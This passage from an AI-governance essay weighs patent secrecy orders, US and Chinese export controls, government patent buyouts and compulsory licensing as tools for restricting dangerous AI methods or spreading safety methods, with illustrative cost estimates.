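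| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The video *Your patent sucks* counts 6,543 secrecy orders in effect in fiscal 2025 and 18 new ones on private inventors. These figures come from the patent office by way of the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Most orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. The totals do not show how many orders concern AI, and the government's current list of sensitive technologies is secret. A list from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable rafts.

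Secrecy orders are a weak way to contain an AI method. They apply only when somebody files for a patent, so a company that keeps its method as a trade secret avoids the review. An order also cannot withdraw a paper that the inventor published before filing. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013, which widened the exceptions for early disclosure, made secrecy orders less effective.

The orders also have drawbacks. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a 1980 House report called this right "more illusory than real", as Nestor notes. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studied more than 11,000 orders from the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but companies that received them moved their patenting into other fields, and fewer later inventions built on the hidden work.

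### Export controls

Export controls can cover unpatented know-how. Under US rules, an engineer who explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague may have exported it, even if both are in California. But the rules generally exempt published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind that rule.

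China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

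Because published work is exempt, a Chinese developer that has described a monitoring method in a paper can discuss the published method with an American company without a licence. If it has kept the method private, it may need a licence, depending on the final list. The controls therefore hinder private exchanges between safety teams in different countries more than open publication. The exemption also means that the controls cannot restrict a dangerous method once somebody has published it.

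### Buying out patents on dangerous methods

In a buyout, a government buys a patent from a willing owner. Governments have usually done this to spread an invention. France bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in 1839 and published the process. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 that governments use auctions to find a fair price. Companies would bid for a patent, and the government would pay the owner a price based on the bids. The government would usually then make the invention free for everyone to use. It would sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder so that companies had a reason to bid seriously.

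Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests using buyouts to restrict an invention instead. He thinks they might give regulators more control over dangerous advances, while still rewarding inventors, if progress comes to depend more on new ideas than on larger training runs. He mentions the idea only briefly and does not estimate the cost.

Buying training methods from developers could be very expensive. Suppose a new method would add $3.4 billion a year (5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026) to a leading developer's profits for two years. The developer would want at least $6.8 billion to give it up. Buying three such methods a year would cost more than $20 billion.

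For this money, the government would get a patent with the same weaknesses as one that activists might use to slow AI. Infringement is hard to detect, rivals can design around the patent, and developers in countries where the patent doesn't apply can use its published description. Caputo doubts that governments can restrict ideas for long, citing how quickly DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's o1. If rivals found a substitute after eight months, the government would have paid $850 million for each month of delay.

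A secrecy order issued before publication could keep the description from foreign developers. But the patent office cannot grant a patent while the order is in force, so the government would have no patent to enforce against a company that discovered the method independently. Large payments would also give researchers a reason to look for dangerous methods to sell.

A buyout suits a safety method much better, because publishing it helps. In the earlier example, a company gains 10 from keeping a safety method exclusive and bears only 200 of the 1,000 in harm from a rival's accident. Sharing the method would cost the company 10 and reduce its expected losses by 4, so it would accept any payment above 6. Everyone else would gain 16, so a government could pay 8 for the patent, working code and some of the engineers' time and still leave the public better off. The government's main difficulty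 would be finding out that the method existed and what it was worth, since the owner would have good reason to exaggerate its value.

### What compulsion costs

A compulsory licence may set the royalty too low to justify the research, though it looks cheaper for the government than a buyout because users pay the royalty. Suppose a company can spend $20 million on a safety method that has a 50% chance of working and would earn the company $60 million if it did. The expected return is $30 million, so the research is worthwhile. If the company expects compulsory licences to cut those earnings to $30 million, the expected return falls to $15 million and it will not start the research. A royalty that left it with $44 million would preserve an expected profit of $2 million. An official would have to set the rate without knowing most of these numbers.

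A company can also avoid a compulsory licence by not patenting the method. Many developers already prefer to keep training methods secret, and the threat of compulsory licensing could lead others to do the same. Compulsory licences would then apply mostly to methods that outsiders could observe for themselves.

Compulsory licensing would bring little benefit at present, because AI developers have few known safety patents and rarely enforce them. It makes most sense when a mandatory safety standard depends on a patent and the owner refuses to license it or demands an excessive price. The owner has already published the invention, so a compulsory licence would not drive that method into secrecy, and a reasonable royalty would still reward the work. If a company has never disclosed a method, a government will usually have to pay the company for its help.
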